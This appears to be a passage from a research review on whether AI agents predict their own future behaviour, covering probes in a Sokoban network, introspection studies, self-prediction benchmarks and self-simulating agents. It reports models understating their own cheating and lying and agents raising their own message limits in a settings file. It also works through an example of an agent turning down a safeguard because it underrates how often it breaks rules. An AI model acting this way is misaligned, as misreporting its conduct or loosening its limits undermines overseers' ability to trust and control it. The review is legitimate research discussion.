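Both facts depend on what the network does later, so an observer can't know them until the game is over. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums, to recover both facts about a square from its 32 numbers. They also trained probes on the board alone, to check that the first probes weren't just working out the answers from the positions of the boxes. The board-only probes did much worse, so the network does represent its own later actions.

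Across the whole board, the decoded predictions usually form routes from boxes to targets. The network seems to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and it sometimes drops a short route that turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes became better predictions of what the player went on to do.

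To test whether the network uses these routes, they designed levels with a short and a long path to the same result. The network normally takes the short path. For squares on that path, they added to the network's activity the pattern that a probe reads as "never". They also added a pattern for starting along the long path. The paths were for the player to walk in some levels and for a box to be pushed along in others. They counted an intervention as successful only if the player then solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they added patterns of similar strength taken from untrained probes.

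| Layer changed | Walks the long way | Walks the long way (random pattern) | Pushes the box the long way | Pushes the box the long way (random pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence of causation. With the board and targets unchanged, the network adopted an instrumental subgoal, getting a box to a square halfway along the longer route, because Bush and colleagues changed its representation of its own later moves. The random patterns sometimes worked too, with widely varying results, so the most convincing figures are those for pushing boxes after a change to the third layer.

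It is less clear that the representation is a prediction. "I will go left at the junction" can report what someone expects to do or what they have decided to do, and these experiments don't separate the two. The patterns might even work as simple commands to move. But Bush and colleagues show examples in which intervening at a few squares changed the decoded route elsewhere on the board, as we would expect if the network was revising a plan. However, they also renewed the "never" pattern at every step, so the network had no chance to correct its plan and use the short route, which was still available.

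The study also covers only moves in the network's own plan. A sophisticated chooser, like Ulysses, predicts choices that it would rather not make. The Sokoban experiments don't test whether the network prepares for its own mistakes.

### The dispute over privileged access

When asked what it would do, a language model that has read a great deal about AI assistants could describe a typical one and be roughly right about itself. Philosophers use *privileged access* to mean the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you can tell you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. A language model has privileged access to its behaviour if it can predict that behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence could.

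The current dispute began with *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own responses in hypothetical situations. The model predicted them better than a second model that had learned about the first one's behaviour. They took this to show that the first model had information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation. A model may predict itself better than another model predicts it simply because the two learned from different data, or tend to learn different things from the same data. The study compared models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no more closely than those of other models. According to *Self-Reference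 in Large Language Models* (2026), the study covered 21 models and attributed the agreement it found to similarity between the models.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied a similar test to a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. The later study gave other models the same prompt and sentence and asked them to judge the temperature. The model that had written the sentence was no better at this than the others. For example, it generally reported a low temperature when asked for a "factual" sentence, but anyone could make that guess from the prompt.

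Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection in the strong sense. The model would also need to represent its internal states as internal states, in the way that some computer programs can obtain descriptions of the values they are using. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that their model could have answered by running the computation that produces its response and reporting the result.

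This is a fair objection to calling the result introspection, but it matters little for planning. To plan around its later choices, an agent needs a correct forecast of them, and simulating itself is a good way to get one. The more important limit is which choices it can simulate.

### Noticing an altered state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the internal activity a model associates with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and then added that pattern back into the model's activity while it was doing something else. When he asked models whether they noticed an injected thought, the best ones, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings.

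In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the reply, it described the word as intentional. Its judgement about whether it had intended the word therefore depended on its earlier internal state. But this experiment tested judgements about a past action rather than predictions of future ones, and Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable.

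Singh and colleagues question what such a model detects. They added trials in which the prompt's wording, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, even though they had been told to distinguish the two. The models may notice only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this check on the model Lindsey tested, because only Anthropic has the necessary access.

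### Predicting a single answer

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 796 questions across four tasks. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first, so that they couldn't write out their usual response and read off the result.

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Predict one of the first ten words of its own reply | 38–60% |
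| Ethical dilemmas | Predict which of two actions it will choose after reasoning | 54–70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Tell which of five similar questions led to its reply | 36–61% |
| Clues | Write ten clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a word | 91–99% |

Llama 3.3 70B led on the two tasks that involve predicting later behaviour, Grok 4.1 Fast on reconstructing prompts, and GPT-4o on the clue task. The clue task is the closest to preparing for a later self, because a good clue is one that a copy of the model will interpret correctly. But scores on this task are so high that it hardly separates the models.

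Naphade and colleagues then asked the models to predict one another. On average, each model predicted itself better than the others predicted it (p = 0.021), and the researchers conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The objection about differences between models applies here too. A model can also begin computing its reply as it reads the prompt, even if it isn't allowed to write anything down.

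Predicting a decision made after reasoning is more useful for planning, because an agent could use the prediction to judge whether the reasoning is worth the time. In these tests, Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reason through each dilemma several times and measured how often it chose each action. The model's prediction was much closer to these frequencies than its immediate answer was, and they take this as definitive evidence that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour.

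That conclusion seems too strong, because their measure heavily penalises overconfidence. Suppose the model chooses action A 70% of the time after reasoning, but its immediate answer gives A a probability of 99%. The measured difference is about 0.78. Giving each of the two actions 50% would reduce it to about 0.08, although that prediction contains no information about the model. Asking a model to predict its considered decision may just make it less confident. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, is consistent with this. When asked for a prediction, the model spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma.

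They also show that training a model to behave a certain way can teach it to predict that behavior, even if it isn't trained to make such predictions. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to 500 questions with particular words chosen at random. Afterwards, the model was better at saying what its first word would be.

### Predicting a general tendency

An agent deciding whether it can trust its later self usually needs to know how it tends to behave across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models can predict their own behaviour, using nine sets of tests that cover discrimination, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and other conduct. In one set, the model answers a question correctly and a user then objects. The model gives in more often on some subjects than on others, and they measure how well it can predict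 which subjects those are.

They used six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, making twelve entries. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and compared each model's predictions with those of other models.

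| Information available | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28 for a different model that read the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.35 for other models' predictions about themselves |

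Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions fitted the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. The gap should have been wider if the models had much knowledge specific to themselves. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour, with no input from the model itself, gave a fit of +0.53.

If all the models behaved alike, there might have been little such knowledge to have, and on some tests they did behave alike. In the test of ability, only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. But the model-specific shares were largest in the discrimination test and two tests of agents carrying out tasks, where the correlations for direct self-reports were −0.11, +0.01 and +0.08. When the models were shown the exact questions, the agent results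 are weaker evidence, because the models saw only the start of a long interaction.

Frontier models did no better on this measure, although the uncertainty is wide enough that they could be modestly better. One result slightly favours self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the average behaviour of other models, a model's predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with its behaviour at +0.12. But they point out that a model could achieve this just by reading the questions well.

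These findings are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who studied responses to single prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model processes a prompt, it computes something about its reply in the same step, and training can teach it to report this. No single computation represents how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Models may therefore have some advantage in predicting what they are about to do, but little or none in predicting their general tendencies. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the evidence for privileged access mixed.

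Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions about itself, but the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed the model's behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before. Adding a policy to Self-AIXI's self-model raised the same difficulty.

A language model could still plan reasonably well by estimating how AI agents usually behave, or by using records of how similar models behaved. Relying on its own self-reports would be riskier because they are too favourable. Direct self-reports were 0.19 lower than the measured rates on average, and the models gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

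This bias could lead an agent to turn down a useful commitment device. Suppose it breaks a rule in 25% of cases and loses 10 units of value each time, while a safeguard that prevents breaches uses up 1 unit per case. The safeguard is worth having, because the agent's expected loss without it is 2.5 units per case. But if the agent underestimates its breach rate by 19 percentage points, putting it at 6%, it expects to lose only 0.6 units per case and declines the safeguard. People who underestimate their present bias make the same kind of mistake.

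### Agents that simulate themselves

Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, program their agents with instructions for using predictions about themselves, which the designers of the systems discussed so far didn't do. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has goals, beliefs about its surroundings, and intentions, which are goals it has committed to pursuing. Its developer supplies a library of plans, which gives the agent a ranked list of options in each situation.

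Suppose an agent has to cross a grid from top to bottom, and its developer has told it always to move to the neighbouring square nearest the destination. This works on an open grid. If a wall is in the way, the agent reaches it, steps right, finds that the nearest square is now to its left, steps back, and repeats this forever.

Hübner and colleagues give the agent a model of its environment and let it run a copy of itself in simulation before it acts.

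1. The copy takes the agent's preferred option in the present situation. The environment model then gives the next situation, the copy takes the preferred option there, and so on.
2. The simulation stops if the copy reaches the goal or runs into a problem. A problem can be a missed deadline, a forbidden situation or, in this example, a return to a square that the copy has already visited.
3. If the copy reaches the goal, the agent proceeds as programmed.
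4. If the copy runs into a problem, the agent searches through its other options. It looks for a sequence of actions leading to a place from which a copy following the usual preferences would succeed.
5. The agent adds this sequence to its library as a new plan, follows it, and then returns to its usual preferences.

Simulating its own behaviour saves the agent a lot of computation. An ordinary planner considers every possible action at every step, so the number of futures grows exponentially. The copy takes only one action in each situation, so the agent can check its present intention by following a single future. The search in step 4 branches only over options in the library, and it can stop well before the goal.

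For example, the agent may have three options that leave it 10, 11 and 12 steps from its destination. It prefers the first, but the simulation shows that it leads to a dead end. If the second option leads to the goal, the agent takes it, because that option is closer than the third to what the developer intended.

Hübner and colleagues compared several versions of the agent on a grid with a straight wall. Three of them search for alternatives but differ in where along the predicted path they look.

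| Agent | Reaches the destination? | Actions taken | Situations simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look ahead | No | Goes on forever | None |
| Looks ahead and gives up if it foresees failure | No | 0 | 10 |
| Changes course as early as possible | Yes | 15 | 8,414 |
| Changes course partway along | Yes | 15 | 6,415 |
| Changes course as late as possible | Yes | 19 | 2,578 |

All five agents have the same goal and the same list of preferred options. The second differs from the first only in predicting its own behaviour, and that prediction makes it drop its intention. The other three also search, and they use the same kind of prediction to decide where to go. Each of these three adopts the subgoal of reaching a place from which its ordinary way of acting will work. Kumar and Kokotajlo described this as passing a task on to a better-placed later self. We can be sure that self-prediction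 causes the subgoal because the program is written that way. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't suggest that other agents would learn to do this.

The agent's self-model is also wrong in one respect, because the copy it simulates can't look ahead. The agent therefore predicts what it would do if it stopped making predictions. This does little harm if the environment never changes, because the agent finds a complete route before it sets out. When Hübner and colleagues let walls appear and disappear, the agent reran the simulation as it moved. It could then avoid a wall later that would trap the copy, so it might take a detour now to prevent a mistake it wouldn't have made. Giving the copy the same foresight would require a simulation inside the simulation, another inside that, and so on.

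In a changing environment, the agent also has to decide how far ahead to trust the simulation. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps so far and stops when the product falls below a set level. If each step is 97% certain and the level is 0.9, it looks three steps ahead.

At that level, when a wall changed on about one step in ten, the agent crossed the grid before its deadline in only 30% of attempts because it searched too long for routes. A level of about 0.3 worked better. When walls changed on most steps, a high level was best, mainly because it stopped the agent from searching. In that case, picking an option at random whenever the preferred one led to trouble worked about as well. So even an agent that correctly predicts its own failure may gain little from planning around it if its surroundings will soon change.

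### Preparing without a measured prediction

Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, tested whether language-model agents would prepare for a task without being told to. In one task, an agent has to solve a long series of problems, but a settings file limits how many messages it can send. It can finish only if it first finds the file and raises the limit. In another, the agent explores a computer system knowing that it will later have to answer questions about the system, so it has to judge what it will need to know.

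The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly always solved the problems when there was no obstacle. They changed the settings about half the time when the instructions explained how, and did worse when they had to discover themselves that the settings needed changing. No model passed the hardest versions, even when Fronsdal and Lindner counted only the best of ten attempts. These models date from 2024, so their failures are poor evidence about current systems.

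Their successes are hard to interpret too. An agent might raise the message limit because it expects to run out of messages, or because the file that sets the limit looks like something to fix. Fronsdal and Lindner attribute the few successes on a related task to luck. They recorded whether the agent prepared, not how many messages it expected to need, so a success shows at most that the agent could predict the problem and also prepared for it. To test whether the prediction caused the preparation, they could have varied how many messages the agent expected to send while keeping the file equally easy to find. If agents changed the limit only when they expected to exceed it, that would be evidence that it did.

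There is some evidence that capable models act consistently with the probabilities they report. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, such as deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number representing the model's degree of belief could predict most of its answers, while weaker models were much less consistent.

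These beliefs concerned patients, players in a game and the results of experiments, not the model's own later actions. Smolin and Wilder also inferred the beliefs from the models' answers and didn't change any belief, so the study doesn't show that a belief caused a decision. If models' choices were just as consistent with their beliefs about themselves, a capable model that expected to fail would tend to choose accordingly. Because models predict their own tendencies poorly, it might then prepare for the wrong failures.
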